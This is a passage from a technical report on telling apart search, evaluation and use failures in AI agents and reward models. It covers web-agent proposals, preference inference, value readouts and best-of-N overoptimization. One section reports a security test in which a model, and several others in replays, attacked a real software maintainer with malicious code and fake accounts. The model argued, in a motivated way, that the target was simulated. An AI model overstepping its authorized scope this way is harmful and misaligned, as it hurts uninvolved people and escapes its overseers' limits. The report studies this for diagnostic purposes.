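Programs can also seem to be missing because of formatting errors. In another experiment, with Qwen3.6-27B, about three quarters of the LiveCodeBench answers lacked the code-block markers that the scoring software looks for, and none of those answers passed. For 93 of the 175 tasks, none of the 50 attempts had the right format. Counting those tasks as search failures would suggest that the model couldn't produce a solution, when it may have written one that the software couldn't read. It's worth reading some of the failed attempts before trying to improve the proposer.

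### A web agent and its missing actions

In *Best-of-Q*, Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026) counted missing and misranked options for an agent that operates websites. At each step, a vision-language model, which reads screenshots as well as text, proposes three actions. A small value function, called a Q-function, scores them, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposing the actions, this method raised the success rate from 38.8% to 55.7% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 590 tasks on real websites.

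To find out what still held the agent back, they examined one Google Flights task, searching for return flights between Chicago and London. The agent consistently failed it, while an agent using the stronger model GPT-4.1 consistently succeeded. They used the actions from a successful GPT-4.1 run as the reference and checked whether the smaller model had proposed them.

| What happened to the reference action | Share of steps |
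|---|---|
| Not proposed | 50.3% |
| Proposed but not selected | 36.2% |
| Proposed and selected | 13.6% |

The reference action was missing from the proposals more often than it was misranked. Biré and colleagues conclude that the proposals are the main bottleneck, but this difference doesn't show that better proposals would help more than better selection.

The Q-function selected the reference action in 13.6% of steps. In another 36.2%, the action was among the candidates but the Q-function selected a different one. A perfect selector would choose the reference action in both cases, raising its share to 49.8% of steps. A perfect proposer would include the reference action among the candidates at every step. But the Q-function selected it only 27% of the time when it was available (13.6/49.8), and at that rate perfect proposals would raise its share to only about 27%.

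The same calculation works for any system that proposes candidates and then selects one. Let C be the probability that a good option is among the candidates, and q the probability that the evaluator selects it if it is there. The system then succeeds with probability C × q. *Agentic Router* (2026), which describes an agent for operating computer networks, uses this division to improve the two parts separately. A perfect evaluator would raise the success rate to C, and a perfect proposer would raise it to q. If the two probabilities don't affect each other, perfecting the part with the lower probability gains more. In the flight task, C is 0.50 and q is 0.27, so perfecting the Q-function would gain more.

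Counting failures can lead to the opposite conclusion because it attributes every missing action to the proposer, including actions the Q-function would have rejected. It can detect selection failures only in steps where the reference action was available.

### How far to trust the recalculation

The 27% figure is correct only if the Q-function would select the added actions as often as it selected the ones already there. It might select them more often, if a good action stands out among three poor ones, or less often, because it learned from actions that the smaller model proposed and could misjudge unfamiliar ones. For perfect proposals to beat perfect selection, the Q-function would have to select the added action in more than 36.2/50.3, or 72%, of the steps where it had been missing, which is possible but much higher than 27%.

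A more serious problem is that the analysis uses a single reference path. There are many ways to search for a flight, and a different action may be just as good. A candidate also had to give the same reasoning as the reference step to match, so the right click with a different rationale could count as missing. The GPT-4.1 agent finished in four steps, while a typical failed run took 30. After one wrong action, the smaller agent may be on a page that the reference path never visited, so an earlier bad selection may have caused some of the later missing actions.

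The results suggest that the reference path is too strict. If exactly one of three candidates matches the reference, choosing at random would select it a third of the time, more often than the Q-function did. But across all the Google Flights tasks, the agent succeeded 42.7% of the time with the Q-function and 24.4% with random selection. Either this task was unusually hard for the Q-function, or some of the actions it chose instead of the reference were fine.

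It is also only one task, and the agent always failed it. We can't use the percentages to estimate how often proposals or selection limit the agent on the other 589 tasks.

Two other experiments in the paper are better evidence for its conclusion, and together they make a two-by-two comparison across the whole benchmark. One replaces the proposer with a model about ten times larger, and the other uses GPT-4.1 instead of the Q-function to choose among the candidates. The Q-function is the same in both rows.

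| | Q-function selects | GPT-4.1 selects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposes | 55.7% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B proposes | 71.3% | 73.6% |

The larger proposer gained 16 to 19 points, while using GPT-4.1 as the selector made little difference. The larger proposer is clearly the better of these two upgrades. The table doesn't show what a perfect selector would gain, because GPT-4.1 did about as well as the Q-function and may also make many mistakes.

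Besides supplying missing actions, the larger model makes the evaluator's choice easier. Choosing at random among its three proposals gave a success rate of 58.3%, slightly above the smaller model's rate with the Q-function, so many of its proposals must have been acceptable. The choice would be harder if a proposer kept the old candidates and only added the missing one.

When Biré and colleagues asked for more candidate actions per step with the smaller model, success did not rise, as it might have if missing actions were the main problem. It was 55.7% with three candidates, 53.9% with five and 54.5% with eight. A second Q-function, trained on data with five candidates per step, did no better with eight candidates (52.1%) than with three (53.1%). They suggest that the extra candidates were often fillers, such as refreshing the page, and that the Q-function had trouble with actions unlike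 those in its training data. The first explanation describes a search failure and the second an evaluation failure. Counting how often the reference action appeared among the eight candidates would help to separate them.

### Failures with two causes

The flight task shows why two sensible ways of counting failures can give different results. An agent can fail to consider an option that its evaluator would have ranked too low anyway. This is a search failure if we count missing proposals, but an evaluation failure by Ng's score comparison. The table covers every case in which a better option existed and the agent chose something else.

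| | Evaluator scores the better option above the agent's choice | Evaluator scores it the same or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Better option was in the set | Use failure | Evaluation failure by both counts |
| Better option was missing | Search failure by both counts | Search failure by the count of missing proposals, evaluation failure by the score comparison |

Suppose an engineer examines 100 failures. In 30 the better option was in the set but had a lower score, in 15 it was missing but would have had the highest score, and in 55 it was missing and would have had a lower score. Counting every missing option as a search failure gives 70 search failures and 30 evaluation failures. Comparing scores gives 15 search failures and 85 evaluation failures. Both counts are correct, but the first classifies failures by whether the better option was in the set, and the second by whether it would have

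had the highest score if it were.

| Practical question | What to count | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| How many would a perfect evaluator correct with the current candidates? | In the set, misranked | 30 |
| How many would adding the better option correct with the current evaluator? | Missing, would rank first | 15 |
| How many need a better proposer, whatever else changes? | All missing | 70 |
| How many need a better evaluator, whatever else changes? | All misranked | 85 |
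| How many need both? | Missing and misranked | 55 |

A team can use the first two rows to estimate the effect of its next repair. The next two are more useful for planning a longer project, because they show how many failures will remain if the team never works on one of the parts.

Filling in this table requires a log of the candidates and a score for each missing option. For the web agent, the Q-function would have to score the reference action in the 50.3% of steps where it was not among the candidates. This would replace the assumed 27% with a measured value.

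### Sharing the credit between repairs

When a failure needs two repairs, whichever is made second appears to solve it. One response is to use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages the gain from adding a part over every order in which the parts could be added. With two parts, it is the average of the gain when the part is added first and the gain when it is added second.

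On the flight task, perfect selection is estimated to add 36 points if introduced first and 73 if introduced second, an average of about 54. Perfect proposals add an estimated 14 points if introduced first and 50 if introduced second, an average of 32. The evaluator therefore accounts for most of the gain, although missing actions were the most common failure.

The number of versions to test grows quickly with the number of parts. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They start with a small language model in all four roles and substitute another model in every possible combination of roles, which makes 16 versions. Each module's Shapley value measures how much the substitute improves on the small model in that role, not how far the module is from perfect.

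A component's average effect over all orders may be a poor guide for a developer deciding whether to add it to a particular agent. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language model agents. On 100 school mathematics problems, memory had a slightly positive Shapley value, but adding it to an agent with tool use, reasoning and reflection lowered the share of problems solved from 43% to 42%. Adding planning as well lowered it to 24%, a loss of 18 points, although planning's average effect was a loss of only about 6 points. These figures are rough because there were so few problems.

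## What behaviour cannot show, and what internal evidence adds

Comparing scores and replacing components both require access to the agent's parts, but an engineer often has only a record of what the agent did. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, for the closely related problem of inferring an agent's preferences, such a record is not enough on its own, however long it is.

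Armstrong and Mindermann were studying inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer people's preferences from their actions. These methods usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. People also make systematic mistakes, so their model of behaviour has two parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π when p(R) = π.

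For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function, namely the one that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. More observation can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

### Explanations that always fit

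Suppose an agent deletes a storage volume when it could have asked an engineer, and reruns a failed test when it could have skipped it. The sensible explanation may be that it wants to finish its work without losing data, but mistook a live volume for a test copy. Each explanation in the table fits both choices just as well.

| Explanation | Reward for what the agent does | Reward for the alternative | How the planner chooses |
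|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser of an odd reward | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser of the negative reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Ignores the reward and follows the policy |

The optimiser never makes a mistake, because its reward function gives it a point for whatever it does. The minimiser always takes the action with the lowest reward, and the indifferent planner's reward is always zero. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs of planner and reward function degenerate.

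The sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. In it, every reward has the reverse sign, and the planner reverses the signs again before choosing, so the two changes cancel. This explanation implies that the agent wants to lose data and that all its careful work on other days was a series of mistakes.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, absurd as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Applying a planner to a reward function that fits with it produces the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only that shortest program and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 point to whatever the policy does", which makes it one of the simplest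 explanations available.

The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. But even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its mirror image would be only slightly longer, so preferring short programs would hardly help us distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

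Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem, and neither does requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. A designer could invent a programming language in which the right explanation is a single character, but only by already knowing that explanation.

It helps to add an assumption about the agent, which the observations can't supply. The most common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the perfect minimiser, but it makes systematic mistakes look like preferences, so someone who makes the same bad choice every day will seem to want the result. Other methods assume a particular bias, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate its strength together with the preferences. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions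 of this kind.

### When the true values are known

The theorem separates what an agent values from its planner, which is everything else that produces its behaviour, including searching for options, predicting their outcomes and acting on the resulting ranking. An engineer investigating a deleted database usually knows what the users wanted, so the true values aren't in doubt. But a similar construction works for the faults inside the planner.

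The table shows three agents that choose the option worth 50 when others are worth 80 and 100, and what each would choose after one repair.

| Fault | Options considered | Agent's estimates | Choice after a perfect evaluator | Choice after considering all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Only 50 | Correct | 50 | 100 |
| Evaluation | All three | 50 ranked highest | 100 | 50 |
| Use | All three | Correct, but not followed | 50 | 50 |

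An engineer could build three such agents that all follow the same policy, whatever that policy is. Their choices would be identical however long the engineer watched, so a record of choices can't show which fault an agent has unless the engineer assumes something about how it works.

One way to test for a search failure is to name the missing option in the prompt. If an agent deletes a volume without asking, but asks first when the prompt mentions asking, it may not have thought of asking before. But mentioning an option also hints that it is a good one, which may change how the agent evaluates it. Diagnosing a search failure this way requires assuming that the hint had no such effect.

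Access to an agent's components avoids the problem because the theorem treats the agent as one function from situations to actions. The three agents are identical as functions but differ in the last two columns of the table, so an engineer who can make the two repairs separately can tell them apart. Querying the evaluator, as in the score comparison, also gives information that isn't in the record of choices.

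Reading an agent's program can reveal what it wants when its behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, and he is betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the winning cards. Her call fits both explanations, but her program could show which is right. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob to win.

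This only works if a variable named "probability of winning" actually represents that probability. In a beam search, a programmer wrote the line of code that selects the highest score, so an engineer knows what the score does. A language model that outputs its actions directly has no such line, so researchers first have to find something inside the network that functions as an evaluator.

### Reading values from a language model

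In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for action values inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the models two tasks. In Grid, a model has 24 steps to cross a map of 5 by 5 cells. It sees only the neighbouring cells, but each prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it has 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches a request, and gets a score from 0 to 1.

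None of the models did well. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 13% of the maps, GPT-OSS on 55% and the larger Qwen model on 58%. In 81% of its attempts, the smaller Qwen model at some point alternated between the same two moves. On WebShop, the smaller Qwen model had the highest average score, at 0.51, compared with 0.29 for the larger Qwen model and 0.25 for GPT-OSS.

In Grid, the value of a move depends on the length of the shortest remaining route to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. If the goal is three cells above the agent and the cell directly above the agent is blocked, moving left or right leaves four steps, while moving down leaves six. This definition uses only what the agent has seen, so it doesn't count a move as a mistake because of an obstacle the agent couldn't know about.

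WebShop has no such formula, so Luo and colleagues estimated the value of clicking on a product by having the model make that click and continue shopping, 40 times over, and averaging the final scores. They compared products that the model often clicked at that point, and left out the search queries it could have written.

They then trained a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In Grid, the readout predicted the values of the four moves. In WebShop, it predicted which of two products had the higher value. They used activations from when the model processed the prompt, before it wrote anything. The table compares the readout with the model's choice, as percentages of the situations tested.

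| Task and model | Both right | Choice wrong, readout right | Choice right, readout wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

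In Grid, the models chose wrongly while the readout was right in 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, and the reverse happened in only 0.1% to 1.8%. A search failure is unlikely to explain this, because there are only four possible moves and the prompt names the neighbouring cells. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models can represent the values of their actions without reliably using those values to choose. In this report's terms, that would be a use failure.

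### Does the model use what the readout finds?

The table is weaker evidence for a use failure than it appears. The readout learned from the correct values on 1,200 maps, while the models had no training on the task. A trained readout can find information that the model never turns into a ranking. For example, someone with a list of blocked cells has everything needed to work out the shortest route, but may not have worked it out.

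Luo and colleagues have some evidence that more than the list of cells is present. Their readout also ranked moves correctly when the agent had to go round an obstacle, where moving towards the goal is wrong. Another readout could estimate the distance to the goal from every cell on the map, including cells where an obstacle forces a detour. Training the same kind of readout directly on the list of cells would be a useful check. If it did equally well, the readout could be finding the route itself.

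The large difference between the two kinds of disagreement in Grid adds little evidence. The readout was right in at least about 98% of situations, so it could be wrong while the model was right in very few of them. Any nearly perfect predictor would produce the same pattern, even one with no connection to the model.

In WebShop, the readout and the choice seem almost unrelated. For the smaller Qwen model, the readout was right in 84.3% of situations and the choice was wrong in 51.3%. If the two were independent, a right readout and a wrong choice would occur together in 43.2% of situations (0.843 × 0.513), close to the measured 43.9%. The same calculation gives 36.9% for GPT-OSS and 40.2% for the larger Qwen model, against a measured 39.8% for both. There is little sign that the value found by the readout affects the choice among the products compared, but the models may still use value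 to decide which products to consider, since the comparison includes only products they often clicked.

A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the choice changes. Luo and colleagues first changed them in the direction that the readout uses to measure value, which had little effect on the models' preferences. A larger change in the same direction altered preferences at some layers, but not consistently across the tasks.

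They then tried a method they call Natural Value Transport. In Grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and learned how the activations change when the decoded values change. In WebShop, they compared the activations for products with different values. Adding the learned changes in later layers shifted the models towards the actions the readout favoured, and did so more consistently than adding random changes of the same size.

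Finally, they used the readout to pick an action, then used Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. They reported success rates for Grid and average scores for WebShop.

| Task and model | Without steering | With steering | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 14% | 30% | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 58% | 64% | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 59% | 68% | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
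| WebShop, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

Results improved in all six cases, but the Grid test used only 100 maps, so a gain of six successes could be luck. The Grid software also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the highest-scored legal move, which may explain part of the gain.

The steering results show that the activations contain information that can improve the models' choices, but not that the models had already ranked their options correctly. The readout learned from the correct values which actions are good, and the steering then pushed the model towards the action the readout scored highest. This resembles adding a separate evaluator that reads activations, and such an evaluator would also help a model whose own ranking was wrong.

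To establish a use failure, researchers would need to find a ranking that normally determines the model's choices, and then cases where the ranking is correct but the choice doesn't follow it. Changing the readout's values had only a weak effect, which suggests that the readout doesn't capture such a ranking. The models are also small and were instructed to answer without explaining. A larger model that reasons at length before acting may behave differently.

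### When the model writes its ranking down

An earlier experiment works without the readout because the model writes its ranking in words. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 27B a row of buttons with unknown average rewards and 50 presses. They told the model to use upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard method that scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for rarely pressed buttons. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

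The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. But even when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. That button can differ from the right one only when the right one is untried, so in those cases the model wrote that it should try a new button and then pressed one it had tried before.

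If the written scores are the model's ranking, this is a use failure. But the model calculated them because it was prompted to, and it may have chosen using a different estimate, such as the reward it expected from the next press. In that case, it undervalued the information it would get from a new button, which is an evaluation failure.

In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button at the start, and it then did almost as well as UCB. Without that requirement, it had tried only about 65% of the buttons when there were ten. The model could evidently choose well among buttons whose rewards it had seen, so most of its loss came from not trying the others. An engineer could fix that by making the model try every button, without knowing whether it had misjudged the new buttons or had failed to act on its own ranking.

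### An attack the model called harmful

The best-documented recent case of a model apparently acting against its own judgement began with a security test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and targeted a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 test runs.

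During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise, which looks like a prediction error. To test whether better information would have stopped it, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They started from a summary of the model's work, which software regularly substitutes for the full history on long tasks. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

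With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and even with it the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

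This may be an evaluation failure, an error in how the model values outcomes, even though the model seems to know that attacking is wrong and so looks like a case of use failure. "This would harm a real person" is only a prediction. A model can expect the harm and still rank attacking above giving up if it values completing the task more.

The answers and the attacks also come from separate runs. A question about the maintainer prompts the model to consider whether the maintainer is real, which it may never do in the middle of a long task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The model may therefore have made two evaluations, only one of which took the harm into account. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks,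 but they don't have the training details needed to check this.

Other results point to an error in the evaluation during the task. Mythos 5 often argued from poor evidence that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such files too. All the arguments that the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". In a wider test with 100 new scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. In the other runs, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while the newer Claude Opus 5, when it didn't attack, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

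In its analysis of separate incidents, Anthropic found both "biased reasoning" about whether Claude was on the real internet and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. The biased reasoning is a prediction error, while the recklessness could be a valuing error or a use failure.

Two evaluations seem more likely than a use failure here, but the replays can't confirm this because nobody asked the model to rank its options during the task. Researchers could stop it just before the attack, have it rank attacking against stopping and asking for permission, and then let it continue. If it ranked stopping first and attacked anyway, that would be good evidence of a use failure. If it ranked attacking first, its evaluation would be at fault. If it ranked stopping first and then stopped, the question itself would have corrected the choice, probably by making the model consider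 something it had left out.

An engineer could try a similar repair by asking a separate copy of the model about each risky action and blocking those it calls harmful. The replays suggest this would often work once the summary contains enough evidence that the target is real. But with the original summary, Mythos 5 usually didn't say the attack was both harmful and out of scope, even when asked directly, so a check based on that question would probably have missed the original attack.

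## What more search does to an imperfect reward model

A reward model is a separate network, so an engineer can study it without having to find an evaluator inside the agent. One useful experiment is best-of-N sampling, which keeps the reward model fixed and uses it to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of candidates. If the scores of the selected answers keep rising while their true quality falls, the search is finding answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this overoptimization. Training a policy against a reward model can have the same effect, but best-of-N is easier to study because the model generating the candidates doesn't change.

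Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of more search on an imperfect reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, summarise the result as a rise in the reward model's score while true quality peaked and then fell. The translation models that scored an empty output highest are an extreme case of the same problem.

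### Drawing the curve

The engineer draws a large pool of candidates for each problem and scores them all with the reward model. The engineer also needs a more reliable measure of true quality, such as a thorough test suite. For each N up to the pool's size, the engineer considers every possible set of N candidates from that pool, finds the highest reward-model score in each set and the true quality of the candidate that got it, and averages both values over all the sets.

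Suppose a pool has six candidates with scores from 1 to 6, and only those scored 4 and 5 are correct.

| N | Average top score | Reward model picks a correct answer | Perfect selector picks a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 47% | 60% |
| 3 | 5.3 | 45% | 80% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 33% | 93% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 17% | 100% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0% | 100% |

This reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one in six of the eight pairs. It overrates one wrong answer, which does little harm at N = 2 but always gets the highest score at N = 6.

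The average top score can't fall as N grows, so a rising score isn't evidence that the answers are better. The engineer needs to measure the true quality of the selected answers and, ideally, the result a perfect selector would get (pass@N).

| Score | True quality | Perfect selector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Good candidates were missing, and the reward model can recognise some of them |
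| Rises | Flat | Rises | The reward model can't pick out the better candidates |
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The proposer has nothing better to offer |
| Rises | Falls | Rises or flat | The reward model overrates some bad candidates |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | The proposer keeps producing much the same answer |
| Flat | Flat | Rises | The reward model gives good and bad candidates the same score |

Even when all the scores rise, an imperfect evaluator may miss much of the possible gain. At N = 2 in the example, selecting with the reward model gains 14 points over a random choice, but a perfect selector would gain 27.

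### Ways to misread it

Accuracy can fall with more search because the engineer gave the reward model input in an unfamiliar format. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 points by N = 256. When the researchers kept the usual chat layout and masked the question, the fall was only 0.8 points, which could be noise. The change of layout, rather than the missing question, may therefore have caused much of the original fall. With questions and answers in the normal format, none of the four reward models they tested showed a clear decline.

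Noise can also create a peak. Reddy and Karmakar planned to test for a decline by comparing quality at the largest N with the highest quality at any N. They later realised that this test shows a false decline even when quality rises steadily, because the highest of 13 noisy measurements is usually above the true value. It is safer to choose the peak on one half of the data and measure the decline on the other half.

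A flat curve may only mean that the problems are too easy. In another experiment, the judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of 40 programming problems, so no improvement to the judge could have shown up clearly. An average over problems can also be flat because quality rises on some and falls on others.

Finally, the curve stops at the size of the pool. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000, a sample of 32 has about a 3% chance of including such an answer, while a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a fall at a larger N.

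### A bound with one term for each failure

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that separates the benefit of more candidates from the harm. The loss is the average true reward of some better policy minus that of best-of-N. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most of the order of

C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error, the average of (score − true reward)² over the proposer's answers. C measures coverage, and a higher C means worse coverage. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the proposer, averaged over the better policy's answers. If 10% of the proposer's answers are correct, and the better policy gives only those answers in the same proportions, every ratio is 10, so C = 10.

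The first term comes from search. It shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better policy's.

The second term comes from evaluation. Best-of-N can only return an answer that it has drawn, so it returns any given answer with at most N times the proposer's probability. If the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on the proposer's answers, it can be up to N·ε² on the returned ones. Taking the square root gives an error of up to √(N·ε²) in the reward.

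The table uses C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaves out the logarithm and the constants.

| N | Search term | Evaluation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The sum is lowest at about N = 159. Adding candidates gives a net gain up to that point, after which the harm from the reward model's errors outweighs the benefit.

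These numbers illustrate the shape of the bound and can't be used to predict how a particular system will perform. The theorem also requires N to be at least some constant times C·log(1/ε). Here C·log(1/ε) is about 46, so the theorem may not apply at N = 25. And a real system can do much better than an upper bound. However, Huang and colleagues show that for some problems the loss of best-of-N does grow in proportion to √N, so the second term isn't just a product of a loose proof.

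### Why the two failures multiply

Could a cleverer way of choosing among the candidates avoid the loss? Only up to a point. For C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues prove that any selection method will, on some problem, lose at least

√(C·ε²)/4

A reward model with a small average error can still have a large error on rare answers. Suppose the better policy gives only answers that make up 1/16 of the proposer's output, so that C = 16. With ε = 0.01, the reward model could be wrong by 0.04 on every one of those answers and exactly right on all the others, since 0.04² × 1/16 = 0.01². In general, its error on the answers that matter can be √C times its typical error. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the reward model makes the same errors every time it scores those answers.

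| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 16 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C = 64 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Improving coverage from C = 64 to C = 16 lowers this minimum loss by 0.02 with the worse reward model but only 0.01 with the better one. The loss therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for the proposer and the evaluator. The order of repairs mattered in the component replacement test for the same reason. With a perfect reward model, the minimum loss is zero for any C, and poor coverage only increases the number of samples needed.

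The theorem describes the worst case. At least one problem with these values of C and ε is this hard, but most may be easier.

### Errors that slow the gain without reversing it

In the simplest statistical model, more search always helps. Let G be a candidate's true quality and P its score. Suppose they follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a positive correlation ρ. Reddy and Karmakar start by writing the true quality as

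G = ρ·P + √(1 − ρ²)·Z

where Z is everything about quality that the score misses. Z has mean 0 and is independent of P. Best-of-N looks only at the scores, so its choice carries no information about Z, and the chosen candidate's Z is still 0 on average. Its expected quality is therefore ρ times its expected score. A perfect reward model has ρ = 1, so an imperfect one keeps exactly the fraction ρ of the gain at every N.

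| N | Gain with a perfect reward model | Gain with ρ = 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

In simulations with 20,000 trials per point, Reddy and Karmakar's results were within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula's predictions. At N = 4,096, a reward model with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the perfect model's gain.

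More search improves the answers here, but the evaluation loss still grows, from 0.77 to 1.62 in the table. Making up for that loss takes many extra samples. For large N, an imperfect reward model needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect one choosing from N. With ρ = 0.5 and N = 16, this formula gives 65,536. That is an overestimate because N is small, but matching the perfect model's 16 candidates still takes about 3,000.

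### Errors that make quality fall

In the Gaussian model, the part of quality that the score misses averages zero even for the highest-scoring candidates. Best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if the highest-scoring candidates are worse on average than those scoring slightly lower. Gui and colleagues prove this by computing the average true quality at each score rank. At N = 64, nearly half of all choices come from the top 1% of the proposer's output, so the top ranks matter most.

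One cause is a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose good answers have a true quality of 1, bad answers have a true quality of 0, and the two are equally common. Each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, so a score of 10 can come from a good answer with an error of 9 or a bad answer with an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely the good answer is for three standard error distributions.

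| Error distribution | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 | Quality as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 90 | 13,000 | Over 10⁴³ | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace (scale 1) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off at 73% good answers |
| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.04 | Rises, then returns to that of a random choice |

If a reward model's errors are Gaussian, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that an answer with a very high score is almost certainly good. If the errors follow a Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails, the two errors are about equally likely, and a very high score is evidence only of a huge error.

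More search can also lower quality when the reward model makes larger errors on bad answers than on good ones. Quality can fall below that of a random choice, even when all the errors are Gaussian. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, best-of-N failed this way although the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

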